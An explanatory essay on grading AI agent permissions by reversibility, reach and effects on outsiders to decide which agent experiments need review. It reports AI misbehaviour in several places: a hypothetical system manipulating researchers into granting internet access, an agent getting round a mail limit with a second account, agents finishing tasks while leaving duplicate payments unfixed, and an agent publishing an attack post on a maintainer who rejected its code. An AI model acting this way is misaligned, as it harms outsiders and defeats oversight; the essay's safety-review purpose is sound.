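# Grading AI Agent Affordances by Reversibility, Reach and Effects on Third Parties

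## What it means to give an AI agent an affordance, and what a review trigger decides

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that can act on its surroundings as well as produce text. Researchers increasingly give the agents they study real powers, such as a browser, an email account, a budget and permission to run code on other people's machines, along with days or weeks to use them. Some of these experiments could hurt people who have nothing to do with the research, while others pose almost no risk. To review the dangerous experiments before they start, reviewers need a way to identify them.

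Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* uses the example of planning a dinner. A chatbot lists restaurants and free evenings, while an agent books the table and sends the calendar invitations. A mistake by the chatbot leaves the customer with a bad list, but if the agent makes mistakes often enough, restaurants lose money on reserved tables that go unused.

Suppose Ana uses such an agent to arrange dinner for six on Friday. Each use of a tool is a **tool call**, so the agent makes one call to reserve the table and five more to send the invitations. An **affordance** is something the agent's tools, accounts, money, permissions or running time enable it to do. This agent has at least two, because it can book tables and send invitations from Ana's calendar. Ana is the **principal**, the person or organisation on whose behalf and authority the agent acts. The restaurant's owner is an **outsider**,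 someone the agent affects who is not its principal, a member of the research team or a participant who agreed to take part. If Ana is trying the agent out for a study and never told the guests, they are outsiders too.

A principal differs slightly from a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If Ana's assistant hands the job to a specialised booking agent, the assistant becomes the booking agent's user, but Ana remains the principal of both.

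### Where the word comes from

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in a 1966 book. Gibson's *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, gives the best-known definition: the affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, but a surface that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a child, so the affordance depends on the person as well as the surface. Gibson also noted that one object affords many things. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Both points apply to agents. The same browser offers more to a strong model than to a weak one, and an email account that Ana provides for invitations also affords sending two thousand complaints to strangers.

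Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, took up the word for AI auditing. Working at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, they defined available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has in its environment. They then split "capability" into three kinds:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any set of affordances at all.
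- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now. A model that knows how to browse but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with affordances it might obtain from where it stands.

Reachable capabilities are hard to review because an agent may end up able to do more than the tools listed in a research proposal suggest. The paper gives a harmless example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. It also gives a worrying one, in which a highly capable system can contact the world only through a terminal for talking to researchers, and manipulates them into giving it internet access.

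Sharkey and colleagues recommended auditing any proposed change in a system's affordances, with risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. This is probably the closest precedent for a review trigger. They also wanted the amount of auditing to rise with the system's capabilities and affordances, which requires a way to tell whether one set of affordances is larger than another. Their concern was catastrophic risk, so their proposal does not cover cases like the restaurant owner's.

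Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses "affordance" more narrowly, for features of an agent's architecture such as lasting memory, extended planning and free choice of tools. The broader sense suits review better, because giving an agent a bank card can matter a great deal even if the agent has no memory.

### Powers, autonomy and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish an agent's autonomy from the actions it can take and from the capability of its underlying model. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design choice. An agent that can only call a calculator may be highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. If an agent keeps stopping for feedback, it may have little autonomy even with dozens of tools. Developers can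 also build an agent on a very capable model and still require it to consult its user before every step.

Their five levels of autonomy follow the role that the user plays. The right-hand column applies them to Ana's dinner.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help | Ana picks a restaurant and the agent fills in the form |
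| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Ana chooses the guests while the agent looks for tables |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and direction when the agent asks | The agent asks what food the guests like, then books |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear a blockage or sign off on consequential actions | The agent chooses everything and Ana clicks "confirm" |
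| 5 | Observer | Watches the log and can switch the agent off | Ana finds out where dinner is |

Autonomy level alone is not enough to rank experiments, because the difference between levels 4 and 5 can be small. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can earn money poses similar risks to one that earns money alone. They also worry that a disengaged user may rubber-stamp whatever appears on the screen.

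Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give another reason to keep autonomy separate from powers. They use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, and grade it on their own five-level scale: reasoning only over text someone gives the model; safe local tools; read-only access to outside sources; outside changes that are easy to undo; and committed changes such as payments and final submissions. They argue that reversibility is a property of the action and depends on how the tool works and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorised it.

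This seems right, so a research team cannot make an affordance more reversible by promising to keep a person in the loop. A payment that Ana approves is as hard to get back as one the agent makes alone, though her review can lower the chance that a bad payment happens. Safin and Balta account for this by recommending narrower powers for agents that work alone, because people catch fewer errors as autonomy rises. Where a person monitors an agent without approving each step, they are comfortable with the agent reading new legislation and writing briefings, but much less comfortable with it filing contracts. However, their scale tracks only how firmly an action commits someone, so it puts one mistaken filing on the same level as ten thousand.

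Capability is harder to include in a review trigger. A trigger that graded only affordances would treat a weak model and the strongest one available alike if both had the same email account, which seems a mistake given Gibson's point about the child and the chair. Sharkey and colleagues would have scrutiny rise with either capability or affordances. Starting with affordances is practical because a team can list them before the experiment, whereas capabilities are partly unknown. Behavioural tests can show that a system can do something but, as Sharkey and colleagues note, cannot conclusively show that it can't.

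### Triggers and gates

A **review trigger** is a rule, applied before an experiment starts, that determines whether the experiment must go to reviewers and how thorough their review must be. An **approval gate** pauses a single tool call during a run until someone approves it. For Ana's agent, the gate comes just before the reservation goes through. The trigger applies weeks earlier, when someone asks whether a study that lets agents book tables at real restaurants needs review.

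Gates are the more familiar of the two. Sharkey and colleagues suggested guardrails that make an agent ask for human permission before it goes online, spends money, runs code or copies itself. Safin and Balta describe "checkpoints", pauses that occur at a fixed step however confident the agent is. They contrast these with "escalation", where the agent decides when to stop and ask. Escalation takes less human time but relies on the agent's judgement, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential.

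A review trigger is needed even with a good gate. The person at the gate sees one call at a time, and each of three hundred reservations can look reasonable by itself. That person is also usually the principal or a member of the team, so nobody at the gate represents the restaurants. Reviewers who look beforehand at everything the agent will be allowed to do can ask about all three hundred reservations together. But they have to judge before anyone knows what the agent will do, so a team might well want both the gate and the review.

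A review trigger also has to apply again when an agent's powers change. Feng, McDonald and Zhang include this requirement in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent to a new environment, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

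### How US rules sort studies of people

Research on human beings has had a working review trigger for decades. US agencies first published the Common Rule in 1991, and it governs research on people that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. It relies on institutional review boards (IRBs), which have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are nonscientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) reproduces the current version, which provides for three tiers.

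**Exempt** studies fall into one of eight categories. These include many anonymous surveys, research on publicly available data, taste tests, and "benign behavioral interventions" such as having consenting adults play an online game or divide a small sum of cash. Some exempt studies still need a limited check by the board, for instance when researchers keep sensitive survey answers in a form that identifies people.

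**Expedited** review is for research that involves no more than minimal risk and is of a kind on a list that HHS publishes, and for minor changes to studies that a board has already approved. The chair or one or more experienced members can handle it without a meeting. They may approve a study or require changes, but only the full board may reject it. Despite its name, it is neither faster nor less rigorous, according to UMKC's *Expedited Review*, a guidance page from the University of Missouri–Kansas City. The page's examples include studies that collect saliva or analyse voice recordings.

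**Full-board** review applies to all other studies. A majority of members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. The board normally reviews it again at least once a year.

The line between the tiers depends heavily on **minimal risk**. A study meets this standard if the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more probable and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life, or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* (2026) gives the example of drawing a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* raises the problem of whose daily life to use, since a soldier's would set a very different standard from an office worker's. Boards must also decide which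 harms to count. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* entry includes not only physical and psychological risks but also social, economic and legal ones, which a booking or emailing agent seems most likely to cause.

Much of this sorting is based on the kind of activity, which a researcher can look up, but a judgement about risk can then change the result. A study on the expedited list still goes to the full board if the reviewer finds more than minimal risk. A review trigger for agents could work in much the same way.

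The Common Rule's definition of whom to protect is too narrow for grading agent affordances. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. If Ana's study records only what the agent did, the restaurant owner is probably not a subject. Boards weigh risks to subjects before they approve a study, while risks to "others" appear in the duty to report unanticipated problems, which applies after a problem has occurred. A company that pays for its own experiments may fall outside the rule entirely. The questions about AI in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) concern data instead: whether the rule protects people whose records help to build AI applications, and whether AI makes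 it too easy to re-identify anonymous records.

### Why agent experiments need sorting

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend matching scrutiny to risk when monitoring agents already in use. They explain that the simplest policy, equivalent to reviewing every agent experiment, fails because logging every step costs too much and people still have to look at whatever the automated systems flag. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many alerts are false alarms, analysts miss real signals, and 71% of the staff in security operations centres report burnout. Anthropic, the AI developer, matched scrutiny to risk in its filters for policy violations by running a light check on all traffic and reserving compute-heavy analysis for the small suspicious share. This cut the extra computing cost from 23% to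 about 1%.

Those numbers do not transfer from monitoring a running agent to reviewing a proposal, because the jobs are different, but attention is scarce in both. A committee that has just read forty proposals for agents that summarise meeting notes is less able to notice a problem in the next proposal.

Reviewing no affordances is worse for third parties. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An agent in a sealed test environment is a natural candidate for exemption from review. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think even full autonomy may be justified there, though the case for exemption depends on how well the environment is sealed.

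For everything outside the seal, a trigger must be based on measures of reversibility, reach and effect on outsiders. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo what the agent did, and how difficult that would be. One published scale runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Reach is how many people outside the team the agent could affect over the whole run. Effect on outsiders is whether people bear a risk they never accepted, and whether they could find out about it and get a remedy. Ana's reservation is easy to cancel and affects only a handful of people, but the restaurant owner never agreed to be part of a study.

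## Reversibility: when an agent's action can be undone

Many of an agent's actions can be only partly undone. If Ana's agent books a table, she can cancel it but may have to pay a fee. She can also delete an invitation the agent sent, though a guest may already have read it. A rule for sorting experiments therefore needs more labels than "reversible" and "irreversible".

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five **reversibility classes**. The dinner examples below are illustrations.

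| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up a menu |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier version, if no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private guest list that keeps its old versions |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state the principal accepts | Booking a table with a $20 cancellation fee |
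| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing the password on Ana's account |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Emailing the guests |

Waghmare and Sufi designed the classes for approval gates. They suggest that an agent act freely at R0, act and then notify its principal at R1, ask first or stay within an agreed budget at R2, ask about each action at R3, and never act alone at R4. A call with several effects takes the class of the effect hardest to undo. An unfamiliar tool counts as R4 unless trustworthy information about it supports a lower class.

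A review trigger uses one grade for each affordance, so the simplest way to adapt the scale is to give each affordance the highest class among the calls it permits. Ana's email account lets the agent save drafts, which is easy to undo, but also send email, so the account is R4.

Safin and Balta treated reversibility as a property of the action. Waghmare and Sufi treated it as also depending on the setting and on who is trying to recover. The same edit to a private file can be R1 if a backup succeeded just beforehand and R4 if it failed.

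### Restoration and compensation

**Restoration** means returning exactly to the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it:

1. A version history or a backup holds a full record of the earlier state.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Undoing an action takes more than a good record of the earlier state. Ana's bank has an exact record of her balance before a payment, but Ana cannot reset her account to that balance.

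Disclosure fails the condition about outsiders, even if the principal later deletes the message. Suppose the agent attaches Ana's private seating notes to the invitations, and the notes say to keep Carl away from the wine. Ana notices a minute later and deletes the message from everyone's inbox. The inboxes are now as they were, but Ben has read the notes and may tell Carl. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A team can lower the class of other actions by documenting a reason, such as a reliable backup, but it cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

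Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications. If the agent moves a calendar event and the calendar automatically alerts the guests, the action's reversibility class depends on how easily Ana can move the event back. This exception is hard to defend when reviewing experiments, because a guest learns the same thing from an automatic alert as from an email. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two needs clearer guidance.

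**Compensation** means reaching an acceptable substitute for the earlier state at a bounded cost. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to the "saga", a 1987 database technique that splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with another step that makes up for it if something goes wrong later. The paper sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. It classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible.

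The two papers disagree partly because they focus on different people. Zhai and colleagues want agents to cope with users who change their minds halfway through a task, so for them compensation works if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. If the invitation said seven o'clock and Ana meant eight, a correction meets that standard, but it helps Carl much less.

R2 has a similar weakness because the principal decides whether the substitute is acceptable. Ana may be happy with a free cancellation while the restaurant's owner, who turned away another party of six, is not.

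However, the stricter treatment of email puts a wrong dinner time in the same class as a leaked medical record. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity. A trigger that required full review for everything in R4 would apply to every agent that can send an email. The strict class still seems better for review, because other measures can filter out the harmless emails. If graders assumed that a correction would work, they would miss the harmful ones.

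Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. Before an agent acts, their system looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the action, and scores each step:

- A step that exactly reverses a change scores *w*, the confidence that a human expert has in that entry.
- A step that only compensates scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* reflects what the principal does not get back.
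- An external side effect scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72. The system blocks anything below 0.80, so it would not make the booking.

Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will succeed. Their gate raised average task scores in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and customer service type, and it often lowered the scores of stronger models. A strict rule about reversibility may therefore block a lot of legitimate work, although task scores do not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

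### Deadlines, stages and leftovers

A single reversibility class can hide how the chance of recovery changes over time. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2025) describes four workshops at a large technology company, in which 12 experts on language models, AI safety and user interfaces discussed what could go wrong when an agent operates someone's phone. The researchers began with three categories: actions a user can undo instantly, actions that take several steps to undo, and actions that need outside help to undo. The participants concluded that reversibility was far more complicated.

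Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. In some messaging apps, for example, a user can retract a message only within about two minutes. Undoing an action can also get harder as a process moves along. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action may also leave traces or have further effects. Reverting a shared document leaves the edit in its history, and cancelling an order can trigger more confirmation emails.

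In an experiment, the option to undo an action helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A two-minute window is useful when a researcher is watching the screen, but not when the agent runs unattended all weekend. The same affordance can therefore deserve a higher class in an unattended study. Zhang and colleagues also describe someone who turns off a garden watering system by phone, does not realise that the command failed, and finds out from the water bill.

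Some errors cannot be undone even immediately after they are made. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors that AI agents made while doing tasks in simulated software, and followed 30 of the task records state by state to find when each error became impossible to fix. The paper could identify the exact moment in nine cases, and in all nine it was the mistaken call itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the task. Closer monitoring after the fact could help with those 14, but only prevention would have helped with the nine.

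### Testing the undo button

Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on files, version histories, databases and browser tabs.

In the file tests, an agent edited a file, and then either a colleague edited it too or nobody did. The tests covered three ways of removing the agent's work. The simplest restored a saved copy of the whole file. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file after the agent. The last was a **three-way merge**, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to identify the agent's changes.

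| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit disappears | File stays as it is | Only the agent's edit disappears |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit disappears | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

Each combination gave the same result on all four test files. Restoring the whole file therefore destroyed the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. Where the table shows the file unchanged, the method detected a conflict and left the decision for later. This protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place until someone deals with it.

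The next tests used Git, which software developers use to keep successive versions of their files. Saving a version is called a "commit", and the documented way to undo one is a "soft reset", which steps back one version without changing the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but lost Git's data about the unfinished merge. In another test, a colleague made a commit after the agent's, so a soft reset removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

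In one test on SQLite, a widely used database program, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have shown a perfect recovery. Undoing the creation of a table with automatic numbering left an empty bookkeeping table behind. This supports grading table creation as R2 instead of R1.

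In the database tests, SQLite's "rollback" command could not reverse an update, because the tool had already made the change final. But if the researchers had saved the old value beforehand, they could write it back without disturbing a colleague's change to another row. If a colleague had changed the same row, the researchers' method left the newer value alone.

Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained half-written text and then reopened them with the browser's "restore tab" feature.

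| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box saved for the session only | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box saved locally on every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box saved locally once, early on | Full draft | Full draft | Early version |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

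In every browser tested, opening the page's address afresh recovered less, because it restored only what the page had saved in local storage. "Close tab" therefore has no single correct class. An agent that closes a tab might lose nothing, or it might lose an afternoon of its principal's writing. The comparison between browsers is only approximate, because the researchers automated Chromium and Firefox but operated Safari through its ordinary menus.

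These results don't estimate how often recovery fails in real use, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, used invented text, and ran most scenarios on only two or four samples. But one clear failure is enough to refute a claim that an undo always works, and the Git experiment produced one. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally labelled the commit tool R1, and the merge test showed that the label needs a condition.

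### When the agent has to fix its own mistake

The evidence that agents can clean up after themselves is poor. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each of 129 errors could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. They then restarted various models from the moment just after each error.

A complete recovery meant correcting the error, leaving everything else intact and finishing the task. If there was a simulated user, the agent also had to tell them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Those figures include unfixable errors, but even on a subset of errors with a demonstrated fix, the best model recovered completely only 54% of the time when given a plan.

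Agents often completed the original task without repairing the damage. In one set of simulated personal apps, they left the original error in place 40 of the 84 times they completed the task, and some of these errors were duplicate payments.

Attempts at recovery can also cause new harm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. If an agent pays a $1,200 renewal and sees only a connection error, it may reasonably try again and pay twice. A simple rule of retrying after errors duplicated external effects in 53% of 960 trials.

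The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The three tasks whose servers supported these keys had no duplicates. On five tasks with no protection, the retry rule produced a duplicate in all 400 trials. Sah and colleagues used small models, but a stronger model that repeated the same call to the same unprotected server would also produce a duplicate.

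Rewinding an agent does little to undo its actions. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's working memory, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world. A restored agent may have no record of an email it sent, but the recipients still have the email. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving an agent's records than to recovering from bad ones.

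A trigger should give a team credit for a recovery procedure that a person has tested, but little or none for hoping the agent will repair its own errors.

### Relative reachability

Before researchers studied agents that can use email, they tried to define reversibility mathematically for simpler agents that learn from rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts with the **reachability** of one state of the world from another. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *y*) is the highest probability of ever getting from state *x* to state *y*. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is 1 when the agent can get there and 0 when it cannot.

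They then compare the agent's current state *s* with a baseline *s′*, the state the world would be in if the agent had not acted. The **relative reachability** penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set *S*:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum is over every state *x*, and the "max" means that the penalty includes options the agent has closed off but not those it has opened up.

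A simple example is a world with only three states, in which a file is in its folder, in the recycle bin or erased. The agent can move the file between the folder and the bin or empty the bin, but nobody can restore an erased file. If the agent does nothing, the file stays in its folder.

| Starting from | Can reach folder | Can reach bin | Can reach erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
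| Bin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the file to the bin leaves all three states reachable, so the penalty is (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0. Erasing it makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

A discounted version gives a small penalty to changes that take time to reverse, because reachability shrinks with every step needed. If each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, the folder is only 0.9 reachable from the bin, and the penalty for binning the file is now (1 − 0.9)/3, or about 0.03.

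Krakovna and colleagues wanted to improve on a cruder measure based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. That measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest. The R0 to R4 scale shares this limitation, since permanently deleting one file and permanently deleting a hundred are both R4.

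Relative reachability does better, but its penalty levels off as the damage grows. If each vase is either whole or broken, breaking *k* of them puts a share 1 − 1/2ᵏ of all states out of reach. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and above 0.999 for ten, so it barely distinguishes ten from a hundred. Reviewers therefore need to count the people affected separately.

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. When they used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the agent took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it, because eating it is irreversible. They avoided this by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. Restoring a whole file has the same flaw as using the starting state as the baseline,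 because it also erases any changes other people have made since.

A reviewer could not calculate the measure for a real experiment. Its exact form compares every pair of possible states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds, and it gives every state equal weight. Later researchers generalised the measure, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one successor, attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue various other goals.

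### Harm before the undo, and the boundary of a claim

Relative reachability can miss harm that happens before an action is undone. Suppose an agent takes a restaurant's booking page offline on Friday evening and restores it on Saturday morning. If the model of the world includes only the page, every state is still reachable and the undiscounted penalty is zero. But the restaurant has lost a night of bookings. The discounted version penalizes the time it takes to restore the page, but that time has little to do with the value of the lost bookings.

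It can also miss what people now know. After Ana deletes the seating notes, a model that includes only the inboxes will show a complete recovery, even if Ben still remembers the notes.

Recovery plans that reach the same safe state can still differ in ways that matter to people. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for recovering from harm that a computer-using agent had caused. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough ones. They also rated plans on qualities such as avoiding new harm, communicating the problem well, and respecting the user's choices.

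If we respond by adding the lost bookings and Ben's memory to the description of the world, it is hard to decide what to leave out. Even a harmless edit takes time, uses electricity and leaves an entry in a log. If all of that counts, no action is fully reversible, and the scale is useless because every action belongs in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by treating a class as a testable claim about a stated boundary. The claim should specify the state it covers, what has been saved, who has the authority to restore that state, how, and under what conditions. In the Git tests, the boundary included the files, the version pointer, the changes waiting for the next commit and the data about unfinished merges. It excluded timestamps and some internal records. The test with an unfinished merge disproved the claim that a soft reset restores the earlier state within that boundary.

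This answers the objection well, because a claim can be useful without covering every physical trace. However, it gives whoever draws the boundary a lot of power over the class. A team could call the restaurant's outage R1 by counting only the web page, or call a deleted email R1 by counting only the inbox. Waghmare and Sufi prevent the email case by always classing disclosure as R4, but they have no equally firm rule for losses that outsiders suffer while waiting for a repair. Reviewers should therefore ask for the boundary along with the class, and reject any boundary that excludes losses like the restaurant's on Friday night.

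## Reach: how many people an agent's actions can affect

**Reach** is the number of people outside the research team whom an agent could affect over the whole run its permissions allow. An email to five dinner guests and an email to five thousand strangers are both R4, but they differ in reach. The count includes people who agreed to take part, because consent is a separate question.

The reach grades below are an illustration, not a published standard.

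| Grade | People the agent could affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | None | Sorting files on a sealed computer |
| N1 | 1 to 10 | Arranging Ana's dinner |
| N2 | 11 to 100 | Emailing everyone at a small firm |
| N3 | 101 to 1,000 | Messaging the parents at a school |
| N4 | More than 1,000 | Posting on a public website |

Each cut-off is ten times the previous one, so a rough estimate is usually enough to pick a grade. The cut-offs are also arbitrary, and N4 includes both actions that can affect two thousand people and actions that can affect two million.

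Some published measures are coarser still. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' actions partly by whether an effect stays within the user's own objects or reaches someone else. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), designed for agents that organisations build for themselves, has three levels of reach: a single user or small scope, a team or department, and the whole enterprise or the public. Both put a memo to all of a company's staff in the same category as a post that anyone can read.

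### Calculating an upper bound

Nobody knows before a run how many people an agent will affect, but a team can often work out the most it could affect:

*upper bound = actions per day × days × people touched per action*

If a team lets an agent send 50 emails a day for 14 days, each to one person, the agent can email at most 50 × 14 × 1 = 700 people, which is N3. The real number will probably be lower, since the agent may email the same people repeatedly, but graders should use the upper bound because the trigger is meant to catch runs that go wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly defines "blast radius", a common engineering term for reach, as the scope an agent could reach at failure.

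The number of people each action affects is the easiest part to get wrong. If each email can have ten recipients, the bound rises to 7,000 and the grade to N4. A single address may also belong to a mailing list with thousands of subscribers. An email can also affect someone who never receives it, such as a tenant whose landlord gets a complaint about them. If every email affects one such person as well as one recipient, the bound is 1,400 people, also N4.

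*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades individual tool calls, so the same tool can get different grades depending on how the agent uses it, and a bulk export of records can rank well above a narrow search. Reviewers don't know before a run which calls the agent will make, so, as with reversibility, they have to assume the worst call that the agent's permissions allow.

A team that runs several copies of an agent should multiply by the number of copies. Shortening the run lowers the bound, so a two-day pilot of the same email agent could reach only 100 people, or N2. (Long runs also give errors time to build up, which the formula ignores.)

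### Powers with no natural limit

The formula stops working when nobody can tell how many people an action might affect. A public post could have three readers or three million. A faulty update to shared software is similar, because it reaches everyone who installs it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) puts downloads of matplotlib, a free charting package, at about 130 million a month. One person or automated system can download a package many times, but even one person per thousand downloads would be 130,000 people.

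In February 2026 Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each new contribution. The proposal took a few maintainers' time, whereas a published change could have affected all of matplotlib's users. Permission to propose a change therefore deserves a lower reach grade than permission to publish one, though an agent that floods many projects with proposals could reach many maintainers.

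This way of counting is broader than the one in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a recent safety test for agents. *AURA-Eval* defines "scale" as the number of people, files or services that an action touches directly, and uses a separate category, "system dependency", for how much else relies on the thing the agent changes. An edit to a company-wide email template touches one file, so its scale is small, but many teams depend on it. A reach grade should include the people in those teams, because they will send out any mistake in the template.

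A team can often create an upper bound by imposing a hard limit:

| Power | Why the number is open-ended | Hard limit | Grade with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting in public | Anyone can read or share the post | A private forum with 80 members | N2 |
| Publishing a software package | Anyone can install it or build on it | A private download site open to ten testers | N1 |
| Running code on a shared server | A crash can interrupt every service there | A sealed machine with no other users | N0 |

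These limits vary in strength. A forum member can copy a post elsewhere, so 80 is only the number of direct readers.

A limit should lower the grade only if the agent cannot get around it. An agent can ignore an instruction to send no more than 50 emails a day, but it cannot ignore a mail server that rejects the fifty-first. Even the server's limit fails if the agent can open a second account, a problem Sharkey and colleagues described using the concept of reachable capabilities.

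Relying on the agent's own restraint is risky. Shang and colleagues took records of agents at work, stopped each one at a risky moment, changed one feature of the situation and asked a model what it would do next. When they changed the scale and the agent had no safe way to carry out the request, models acted unsafely 57% of the time on average. The change in scale doesn't explain most of those failures, because only 14 of 78 cases that had been safe in the original scenario became unsafe after it. But a mail server that blocks the message is a better safeguard than a model that acts unsafely at either scale.

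### People exposed and people harmed

After Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published an 1,100-word post attacking his character. A post like this can have thousands of readers. Graders would rate it N4 if they counted those readers and N1 if they counted only the person it attacked.

Laboratory safety experts make a similar distinction. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines exposure as contact with, or closeness to, biological material that could cause infection or harm. It treats the consequences separately, because someone can be exposed without falling ill.

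The two counts matter because victims and readers need different responses. The victim of an attack needs someone to take the post down and may need help repairing their reputation. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public reply, even though he considered himself unusually well prepared because he already understood how such agents worked. Readers mainly need a correction, which may not reach them all. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post.

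The best precautions differ too. Limiting how many people can read a harmful post about someone does little for that person if their employer is one of the readers. A ban on posts about named private individuals protects them whatever the size of the audience. Limiting reach is more useful for a faulty software update, because each additional user may be an additional victim.

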